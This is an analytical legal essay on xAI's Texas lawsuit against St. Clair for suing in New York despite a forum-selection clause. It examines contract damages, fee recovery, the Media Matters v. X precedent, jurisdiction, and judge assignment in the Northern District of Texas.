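In April 2026 St. Clair asked the Texas court to throw out the suit. She called it "jurisdictional bullying" and an attempt to use the clause to preempt her own case, Curley reported. xAI replied on August 10, seven weeks after the New York court enforced the clause. It said she had violated the terms by suing in New York and that the lawsuit belonged in Texas, according to Law360.

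The Texas court issued an order in the suit on October 20, and Goldman includes that order in his review of recent rulings on X's and xAI's terms. The order may have ended the suit or let it continue, so the arguments below describe the dispute as it stood before then.

Bullying is not in itself a ground for dismissing a lawsuit. On a motion to dismiss, the judge normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a valid claim. A company's motive for bringing a valid contract claim rarely matters at that stage.

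Under the Texas Citizens Participation Act, defendants who say they are being sued for exercising their rights, including the right to go to court, can seek an early dismissal and recover their legal fees. But the Fifth Circuit held in *Klocke v. Watson* (2019) that the act does not apply to state-law claims in federal court. xAI avoided the act by suing in federal court, though its terms also allowed lawsuits in the state courts of Tarrant County, where St. Clair could at least have tried to use it.

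### What xAI has to prove

If Texas law governs the xAI terms, xAI has to prove that the contract was valid, that xAI kept its own side of it, that St. Clair broke it, and that xAI suffered damage as a result. The Texas Supreme Court listed these elements of a contract claim in *USAA Texas Lloyds Co. v. Menchaca* (2018).

The New York case helps xAI's contract claim because St. Clair conceded there that she had seen the terms, and the judge enforced the forum-selection clause. But a transfer order is not a final judgment, so a judge in the Texas suit might not have to treat those questions as settled.

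St. Clair could argue that a forum-selection clause only identifies the right court, and that the remedy for ignoring it is a transfer. But xAI says in its complaint, which TheWrap quoted, that its terms "obligate" her to bring disputes "exclusively" in the Texas courts. That reads like a promise not to sue elsewhere, and breaking a promise in a contract normally entitles the other side to damages.

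It probably doesn't matter that xAI's complaint accused St. Clair of declaring that she would sue, not of suing. Contract law lets a party sue early if the other side has plainly refused to perform, which lawyers call repudiation. A notice that she was about to ask a New York judge for an emergency order is a fairly plain refusal, and she then sued in New York.

The loss is harder. If St. Clair had sued in Fort Worth, xAI would still have paid lawyers to answer her complaint and oppose an emergency order. Only the extra cost of New York counts as damage. Suppose xAI spent $300,000 on the New York case, and $200,000 of that was for work it would have needed in Texas anyway. Its loss would be the other $100,000, for things like the notice of removal and the motion to transfer. (These figures are invented.)

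Which company paid the New York lawyers also matters. St. Clair sued the parent holding company, while the lead plaintiff in the Texas suit is X.AI LLC. If the parent paid, it would have to claim the money itself, as an affiliate with the right to enforce the terms, or show that X.AI LLC bore the cost.

### Legal fees and the American rule

Texas follows the American rule, under which each side in a lawsuit pays its own legal bill unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. It would be odd if a company could avoid this rule just by calling its legal bill "damages".

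xAI's best answer is that the rule is about the fees of the case in front of the judge. Fees from a separate case can be a loss like any other. In *Akin, Gump v. National Development and Research Corp.* (2009), the Texas Supreme Court held that a client could claim from its former lawyers the fees it had paid in an earlier case, to the extent that their negligence had caused them. That was a malpractice claim, so it doesn't settle whether a company can recover its fees from a user who sued in the wrong court.

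A New York appeals court came closer in *Indosuez International Finance v. National Reserve Bank* (2003). It held that awarding legal fees as damages for breach of a forum-selection clause does not conflict with the American rule. Both parties were financial institutions, which could be expected to understand the risk of breaking such a clause better than someone opening a chatbot account.

The events in the English case *Union Discount v. Zoller* (2001) resemble those xAI alleges. Zoller sued in New York despite a clause requiring him to sue in England. Union Discount got the New York case dismissed but could not recover its legal costs there because, under the American rule, each side usually pays its own lawyers. The English Court of Appeal let it claim those costs as damages. In England, losers usually pay the winner's costs, so the ruling departed less from normal practice there than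 it would in Texas.

St. Clair could reply that the New York case is not really separate from the Texas suit. The two began on the same day and concern the same clause, and the New York judge has ordered her case transferred to the same federal district. If xAI can recover the cost of its transfer motion by starting a second lawsuit, any company with such a clause could do the same whenever a user loses an argument over where to sue. xAI would say that St. Clair agreed to this when she promised to sue only in Texas, and that the promise is worth little if she can break it without paying.

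Chapter 38 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code lets someone who wins a contract claim recover the legal fees of bringing it, but only if they also recover damages. So xAI first needs a loss that the law recognizes. If its legal fees in the New York case qualify, St. Clair might have to pay those plus xAI's fees for the Texas suit.

xAI probably could not rely on a token award. In *MBM Financial Corp. v. Woodlands Operating Co.* (2009), the Texas Supreme Court refused to allow nominal damages for a purely economic loss that the plaintiff could have proved but did not. Without damages, the plaintiff also could not recover attorney's fees under the statute.

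Chapter 38 also lets a party recover its legal costs only for winning a contract claim, not for successfully defending against one. If St. Clair defeats the Texas suit, she would normally have to pay her own costs unless the judge found that xAI had sued in bad faith.

xAI's terms contain another possible route to its fees, a provision requiring users to cover certain losses of the company and its affiliates. American courts often read such provisions as applying to claims by outsiders, such as a copyright owner who sues xAI over something a user did. A judge would probably want clear wording before making a user pay xAI's costs in a lawsuit between the two of them.

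### Media Matters v. X

Media Matters, the watchdog group that used screenshots of ads on X, has made the same argument against X, accusing the company of breaking its own forum-selection clause.

In November 2023, Media Matters reported that X was placing ads for major brands next to pro-Nazi content. Advertisers left the platform, and Musk promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit. X sued Media Matters in Texas that month, and its affiliates sued in Ireland in December 2023 and in Singapore in July 2024, according to Michigan Public's *Media Matters sues Elon Musk's X over 'libel tourism' legal assault*. Twitter UK also sent letters threatening a defamation suit in Britain.

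X's terms at the time required disputes to go to courts in San Francisco County. In March 2025 Media Matters sued there for breach of contract, arguing that X would not follow a clause it had written itself (Media Matters, 2025). Media Matters asked for damages and an order making X drop the Irish and Singaporean cases. It said that defending itself had cost millions of dollars and that it had laid off more than a dozen employees.

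In the July 2025 *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss and/or Transfer*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that legal fees from defending a separate lawsuit can be damages for breach of contract. He cited an earlier ruling from the same court, *Gilbane Federal v. United Infrastructure Projects*, that had applied this to a forum-selection clause. Chhabria, who had already granted part of a request to block the foreign litigation, let the case go ahead.

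X objected that the main precedent, Platte Anchor Bolt v. IHI, allowed fees as damages only where a statute provided for them. But as Chhabria read the case, the court had found that the fees were recoverable as a consequence of the breach and had mentioned the statute only as a second basis.

St. Clair can point out that X, which by then had the same parent company as xAI, argued against the kind of damages xAI now seems to want. The point is fair but has little legal force. Courts sometimes stop a party from reversing a position it took in an earlier case, but usually only if the earlier court accepted that position, and Chhabria did not.

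The more useful part of the order for St. Clair is Chhabria's explanation of why Media Matters needed a separate lawsuit. X's affiliates had sued in foreign courts, and a judge in Dublin or Singapore cannot transfer a case to San Francisco. Chhabria cited *E. & J. Gallo Winery v. Andina Licores* (2006), in which a distributor had sued a California winemaker in Ecuador despite a clause naming California courts. The Ninth Circuit held that the winemaker was entitled to an order stopping the distributor from pursuing the case in Ecuador.

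xAI was not in that position, because a federal judge could order St. Clair's case to Texas, and did. If a separate breach suit is for defendants who have no other way to enforce the clause, xAI did not need one.

X's lawsuit against Media Matters in Texas shows the ordinary procedure for moving a case within the United States. Media Matters asked the Texas judge to send the case to California. He refused, the Fifth Circuit rejected that refusal, and he refused again in September 2025 (Koenig, 2025, *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*). Although Media Matters did not succeed, the judge had the power to order a transfer and an appeals court could review his decision.

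xAI could answer that Chhabria was explaining why Media Matters had sued separately, and did not say that damages are available only when transfer is impossible. A transfer also doesn't reimburse anyone for the cost of getting it. Both points seem right. But the order came at an early stage, when Chhabria had to decide only whether the claim could proceed, so it is not a finding that X owed Media Matters anything. It also applied California and Ninth Circuit law, which a court in Texas need not follow.

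X's terms may limit what it owes a user to $100, and in the order Chhabria had to decide whether that left the case too small for a federal court. He held that it did not, because the limit might be unconscionable and because blocking the foreign cases could save Media Matters more than $75,000. The $100 limit in the xAI terms also protects only the company, so it doesn't cap what a user owes xAI for breaking the Texas clause.

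### Whether a Texas court has power over St. Clair

Without the contract, xAI would struggle to show that a Texas court has jurisdiction over St. Clair, who lives in New York. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that two gamblers could not sue a police officer in Nevada, where they lived, over money he had seized from them at an airport in Georgia. The officer needed a connection to Nevada itself, and knowing that the gamblers lived there was not enough. By the same logic, suing xAI in Manhattan would not connect St. Clair to Texas.

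If the contract binds her, her consent in it solves xAI's problem of jurisdiction over her, even though she gave it in a printed form. In *National Equipment Rental v. Szukhent* (1964), Michigan farmers had signed an equipment lease appointing a New York woman they had never met to accept legal papers for them. The Supreme Court held that this was enough for the company to sue them in New York. The US District Court for the Northern District of California applied similar reasoning against X's foreign affiliates, holding that the clause that bound them also gave it jurisdiction over them.

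Her argument about scope may be less useful than it looks for challenging the Texas court's power to hear xAI's claim. Even if the clause does not cover images that strangers made of her, the Texas suit is about whether she broke xAI's terms, so it directly concerns the contract. A Texas court could therefore have power over her and still decide that she did not break the terms by suing in New York. She would do better to use the scope argument as a defense against the claim itself.

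### Which case came first

When two federal courts have overlapping cases, the court with the later-filed case will often pause, transfer or dismiss it. The Fifth Circuit applies this first-filed rule when the cases overlap substantially, even if they are not identical (*Save Power Ltd. v. Syntek Finance Corp.*, 1997). Both St. Clair cases raise the question of whether the clause covers her claims, but they overlap little on whether Grok is a defective product.

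It is also unclear which suit was filed first. The Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal puts both on the same day but does not give their order. In its complaint, xAI accuses her of announcing a lawsuit. That wording suggests that the company wrote the complaint before she had sued, and may have filed it first.

Filing a few hours earlier would not help xAI much. Courts can disregard the order of filing when a party hurried to court because it knew the other side was about to sue. That exception usually applies to a party that asks a judge to declare that it did nothing wrong, so that it can choose the court. xAI can argue that its case is different because it seeks money on its own claim.

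The company's better response is that federal trial courts have often refused to let the first-filed rule override a valid forum-selection clause. Otherwise, a user could avoid the clause by suing first. This response works only if the clause applies to St. Clair's case, which she disputes.

### Whether the claim belonged in the New York case

Rule 13(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a defendant in federal court to bring a claim against the plaintiff as a counterclaim if it arises from the same "transaction or occurrence" as the plaintiff's claim. A defendant who leaves out a compulsory counterclaim generally loses it. The rule is meant to keep two courts from hearing the same evidence.

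The Fifth Circuit reads the compulsory counterclaim rule broadly. Under *Tank Insulation International v. Insultherm* (1997), a counterclaim is normally compulsory if the two claims raise largely the same issues, depend on much the same evidence, or are logically related, or if a judgment on one would bar the other even without the rule.

St. Clair can argue that xAI's claim is logically related to the New York case because it would not exist if she had not filed that case. The judge there has also already dealt with the clause. xAI can argue that her claims are about images, while its own is about a contract. A jury could decide whether Grok was a defective product without hearing about the terms of service.

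xAI has two technical answers as well. Rule 13 does not require a counterclaim if the same claim was already the subject of another pending case when the plaintiff sued. If xAI filed in Texas before St. Clair filed in New York, that exception might apply, so the order of events on January 15 could matter here too. The other answer is that X.AI LLC does not appear in the title of the New York case, and a company that is not a party has no answer in which to put a counterclaim. Some appeals courts look past this when a parent and its subsidiary are in effect the same opponent.

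The November 2025 terms did not require xAI to sue separately, since they also let it sue St. Clair in New York. But a separate lawsuit gave xAI an advantage, because it is easier to argue that fees from one case can be damages in another when there are two cases.

### What the transfer leaves of the Texas suit

Once the New York case is in Texas, St. Clair is suing where xAI says she promised to sue, and only the past expense remains in dispute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California drew a similar distinction in the Media Matters case, saying that the breach claim concerned what X had already done and that a separate request for a declaration concerned the future. Forward-looking relief would be of little use to xAI after a transfer.

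The objections about competing courts would also be much weaker, because the first-filed rule helps judges choose between courts and both cases would be in the same district. A judge there could combine them under the federal rules or pause xAI's claim until the images case is over. xAI could also ask to add the breach claim to the transferred case as a counterclaim. If both sides won money, the court might subtract one award from the other. For example, if St. Clair won $500,000 over the images and owed $100,000 for suing in New York, she would receive $400,000.

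xAI could add to its claim the cost of responding to her petition to the Second Circuit and to the request to pause the transfer that Mealey's reported in July. She could reasonably answer that the law allows a party to ask an appeals court to correct a judge, and that it would be harsh to charge her for trying.

If the Second Circuit instead agreed with St. Clair that the clause does not cover her claims, most of xAI's case would fail. She would have been entitled to sue in New York, and xAI would have spent its money trying to move a case that could stay there.

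## The choice of the Northern District of Texas

Federal judges in the Northern District of Texas will hear both of St. Clair's cases unless the Second Circuit intervenes. X first named that district in its terms in November 2024, and critics immediately asked why it had not picked a court closer to its headquarters.

### A court far from headquarters

X had moved from San Francisco to Bastrop, a town about 30 miles southeast of Austin, two months earlier. John Coyle, a law professor who analyzed the new clause for Transnational Litigation Blog, was not surprised that X now preferred Texas to California, but he did not expect it to choose the Northern District. Bastrop is in the Western District, at least a three-hour drive from Fort Worth. Most companies choose courts close to home. Dell, which is also based just outside Austin, names courts in the Austin area, and Apple and Microsoft name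 their home counties.

The choice looks at least as odd in xAI's own terms, since X.AI Corp. was based in California.

Coyle also pointed to the Northern District's judges, who have a reputation for sympathy toward conservative causes. Many conservative groups sue there. One group of hedge funds set up a trade association in Fort Worth and promptly used it to challenge federal financial rules in the district. Nolan counted 10 Republican appointees among the district's 11 active judges in January 2026, while ABA Journal, citing Reuters, reported that the Western District has far fewer.

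Goldman bases his accusation of judge shopping on the same geography. He told KQED that companies usually pick a court near their facilities, and that X must think the judges in this district "are more likely to go in their favor". The inference is reasonable, but no public document from X confirms it.

X did not respond when KQED asked why it chose these courts. The closest thing to an explanation comes from lawsuits X filed, in which its lawyers wrote that they had sued in the Northern District because X has users in Texas (Allyn, 2024, *New records show Texas judge on X case didn't sell his Tesla*). X also has users in the Western District, so this doesn't explain why it chose the Northern District instead.

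### The case for letting a company choose

A company does not need a local connection to the court it names. Neither side in *The Bremen* was based in London, but London was a neutral forum that both had accepted in negotiations. X, by contrast, wrote its clause alone.

Sending every dispute to one place also has practical advantages. Coyle suggests that X could say its Texas lawyers work in Dallas. Judges who see the same terms repeatedly may decide disputes over them faster and more consistently. A user who sues there gets a federal judge who took the same oath as one in New York, and she can appeal if she loses.

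The clause also names a district, not an individual judge. Federal law generally lets plaintiffs file in any part of a district open to them, so whoever sues under the clause, whether a user or xAI, can choose the courthouse.

### How the district assigns cases

The choice of courthouse matters because the Northern District's seven divisions each have their own arrangements for assigning cases. Congress leaves those arrangements to each district court. David Godbey, then the district's chief judge, wrote to Senator Chuck Schumer that the chief judge sets them by special order, with the agreement of most of the district's judges (Godbey (2024)).

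The table takes its list of divisions from the *Appendices* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. It uses the most recent assignment orders found for the larger divisions, which are the court's *Special Order No. 3-347* (2022) for Fort Worth and *Special Order No. 3-358* (2025) for Dallas. The information for Lubbock, Abilene and San Angelo comes from Bloomberg Law's *Sole Judge to Hear All Cases in Three North Texas Divisions* (2025).

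| Division | First digit of case number | Who gets new civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 1 | James Wesley Hendrix |
| Amarillo | 2 | Matthew Kacsmaryk |
| Dallas | 3 | Ten judges by random draw; O'Connor gets 5% |
| Fort Worth | 4 | O'Connor 45%, Mark Pittman 45%, Terry Means 10% |
| Lubbock | 5 | Hendrix |
| San Angelo | 6 | Hendrix |
| Wichita Falls | 7 | O'Connor |

According to its appendices, the court assigns each civil case "by random draw", but in five of its seven divisions only one judge can be drawn.

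Single-judge divisions are legal and exist outside Texas too. In *18. The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions*, law professor Steve Vladeck objects to how litigants use them. He distinguishes between choosing a relatively friendly court, which is hard to prevent, and choosing the individual judge. He argues that choosing the judge damages public trust even if the judge behaves perfectly, because the other side knows that its opponent picked him.

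The district's judges defend their system on practical grounds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Chief Judge of the Northern District of Texas Responds to Senator* endorsed Godbey's point that abolishing single-judge divisions would ignore how litigation works in remote places such as Wichita Falls. Godbey also thought a jury trial would have to be held in the division where the plaintiff filed, so a judge from elsewhere would have to travel there.

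In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, recommended assigning certain cases at random across a whole district. The judges of the Northern District met on March 27 and decided not to change how they assign cases. The policy would not have affected xAI's suit. According to Senate Democrats, it applies only to cases that seek to block or require enforcement of a law across a state or the country, and xAI is suing one person over a contract.

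### How the Texas suit reached Judge O'Connor

The Texas suit is numbered 7:26-cv-00005. The 7 stands for the court's division in Wichita Falls, a city near the Oklahoma border. The court's appendices number the other six divisions and list Wichita Falls last, without a number. But the number of X's 2024 lawsuit against the World Federation of Advertisers also begins with 7, and Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update* says X filed it in Wichita Falls. The rest of the number gives the year, the case type (civil) and the sequence number, so xAI's suit was probably the division's fifth civil case of 2026.

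O'Connor was the only district judge the court listed for Wichita Falls in September 2026. If the same was true in January, as seems likely, xAI could have known which judge it would get.

The xAI terms did not point to Wichita Falls in particular. Tarrant County, the only county in the complaint's account of them, is in the Fort Worth Division, and xAI could have filed in either division. In Fort Worth, the chance of drawing O'Connor would have been a little under half, if the 2022 order still applied. (xAI added the state courts of Wichita County to its terms three months later.)

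xAI's reason for filing in Wichita Falls is not documented. Neither side has a known connection to the city, which suggests that xAI wanted Judge O'Connor to hear the case. There are also more innocent explanations. Fort Worth has a heavy caseload, and The Texas Lawbook reports that O'Connor has chambers in both cities, so lawyers may not lose much time by filing in Wichita Falls, the more remote of the two.

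No report identifies which division will receive St. Clair's own case. A California judge sent Trupia's case against X to Texas, and its case number begins with 4, which indicates the Fort Worth division. If St. Clair's case also goes there, the court may or may not assign it to O'Connor, and could reassign it to the judge handling the related suit.

### O'Connor's record in Musk-related cases

President George W. Bush nominated O'Connor in 2007, and he is now the district's chief judge. He is best known for ruling in 2018 that the Affordable Care Act, the main federal health insurance law, was unconstitutional. Before xAI sued St. Clair, he had received at least two lawsuits brought by X.

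The first was X's November 2023 suit against Media Matters. O'Connor owned Tesla stock at the time. According to Allyn, O'Connor's financial disclosure for 2023 shows that he bought shares in January, sold some in June and bought more in September, and that his holding was worth up to $50,000. After taking the case, he made no Tesla trades in the rest of 2023 or the first few months of 2024.

X filed the second suit, against the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, on August 6, 2024. O'Connor withdrew from the case a week later in a two-sentence order that gave no reason. Reuters' *Texas judge in lawsuit by Musk's X against advertisers exits case* (2024) noted that his withdrawal followed reports about his Tesla shares. WHRO's *Texas judge steps aside in Elon Musk's X case against advertisers* (2024) reported that he had also disclosed an investment in Unilever, one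 of the defendants. Federal law disqualifies a judge who owns even one share in a party, so the Unilever stock could explain the withdrawal by itself. The case went to Judge Ed Kinkeade in Dallas.

O'Connor kept the Media Matters case. The group asked him to make X list everyone with a financial interest in the outcome, and mentioned his Tesla stock. He refused in August 2024, writing that Tesla "neither directly nor indirectly holds equity in X". He called the request an attempt to "force a backdoor recusal" and ordered Media Matters to pay X's legal fees for the dispute over it.

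That reasoning would be harder to repeat in the Texas suit, because Tesla gained a financial interest in xAI when it agreed to buy about $2 billion of the company's preferred stock. The agreement came on January 16, 2026, the day after xAI sued St. Clair, according to Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk's xAI cash furnace* (2026). However, the latest disclosures Allyn describes end in early 2024, so O'Connor may have sold his Tesla shares since.

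Even if O'Connor still owns Tesla shares, the law might not require him to step aside. Because Tesla is not a party, he would have to do so only if the case could substantially affect his investment or if a reasonable person would doubt his impartiality. A claim for the cost of litigating in the wrong court is unlikely to move Tesla's share price. No report mentions a request for him to withdraw from the Texas suit.

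His rulings in the Media Matters case have mostly favored X. He allowed its lawyers to demand extensive documents before he decided whether the suit had merit, and in August 2024 he refused to dismiss it.

The ruling closest to St. Clair's dispute came on May 2, 2025, when O'Connor refused to send X's case against Media Matters to California. Media Matters had relied partly on a forum-selection clause, but he held that it had waived any contractual right to a transfer, according to Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*. Media Matters had asked for the transfer more than 15 months after X sued. O'Connor also accused it of gamesmanship and told X to file a brief on whether he should punish it, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2025) recounts. In July the appeals court told him to analyze more fully the eight factors that govern transfers, according to Casady's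 (2025) *Fifth Circuit Tells Judge O'Connor More Analysis Needed in Media Matters, X*. He did so and again refused the transfer.

St. Clair's lawyers would have reason to worry about this record, but it is a poor basis for predicting the outcome of her case. The ruling on the clause dealt with waiver, whereas xAI invoked its clause on the first day. Whether a company can collect damages from a user who sued in the wrong court is a different question. The Supreme Court has also said that a judge's rulings alone almost never prove bias, so St. Clair could not remove O'Connor just by listing his decisions for X.

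### Judge Pittman's order in X Corp. v. Apple

Another Fort Worth judge has questioned why Musk's companies sue there. In 2025, X and xAI filed an antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI, which was assigned to Judge Mark Pittman. On October 1, he ordered both sides to explain what the case had to do with Fort Worth and gave the defendants until October 9 to ask for a transfer.

Neither Apple nor OpenAI moved to transfer *X Corp., et al. v. Apple, Inc., et al* out of Fort Worth. Apple said the case had no factual link to the division but that moving it would be inappropriate at that stage. OpenAI argued that it belonged in California. On October 16, Judge Pittman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas found that the case had "at best minimal connections" to Fort Worth. He wrote that one of the plaintiffs' best points was that Apple sells iPhones there and OpenAI offers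 ChatGPT nationwide, but that by this logic every court in the country would be suitable. The same objection applies to X's argument that it has users in Texas.

Pittman kept the case anyway. He cited the lack of a motion and his duty to respect the plaintiffs' choice, but also wrote that Fifth Circuit precedent left him "no other option". In 2024 he had transferred a challenge to a federal consumer finance rule out of Fort Worth, writing that "venue is not a continental breakfast", and the Fifth Circuit overruled him. He repeated the line in the Apple order and, with some humor, invited the companies to move their headquarters to Fort Worth.

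The Apple case did not involve a forum-selection clause. St. Clair would find it harder to get her case out of Texas, because a valid clause removes most of the factors that Pittman could have weighed. A Texas judge could therefore be as puzzled as Coyle by the choice of district and still keep her case.

### Whether distance or reputation can defeat the clause

A forum-selection clause is rarely unreasonable just because the court is far from the user, as *Carnival Cruise* shows. A plaintiff has a better argument if the court is hours from the company's headquarters, which is some evidence that the company chose it to discourage legitimate claims. That evidence is weak if the company can give an ordinary reason for its choice, such as where its lawyers work.

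An objection based on the judges' reputation was still untested in 2024. Coyle would refuse to enforce a clause if the company admitted it had picked a distant court to get sympathetic judges. He thinks that would be unreasonable and undermine public faith in impartial courts.

Coyle could not imagine X making such an admission. He thinks a court should enforce the clause if X offers a plausible alternative reason, even in a close case. Otherwise judges in one part of the country would be declaring judges in another part biased, which he calls "deeply corrosive". He adds that American courts routinely send plaintiffs abroad despite their objections that foreign judges are biased or corrupt, so Texas judges should get at least the same benefit of the doubt.

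No reported ruling on the X or xAI clause since then has been decided on the basis of judge shopping, although Pitts's reasons for keeping the San Jose case are not public. To test the argument, a plaintiff would need evidence of why X chose the district. The best evidence would probably be X's lawyers' advice about the clause, which attorney-client privilege usually keeps confidential.
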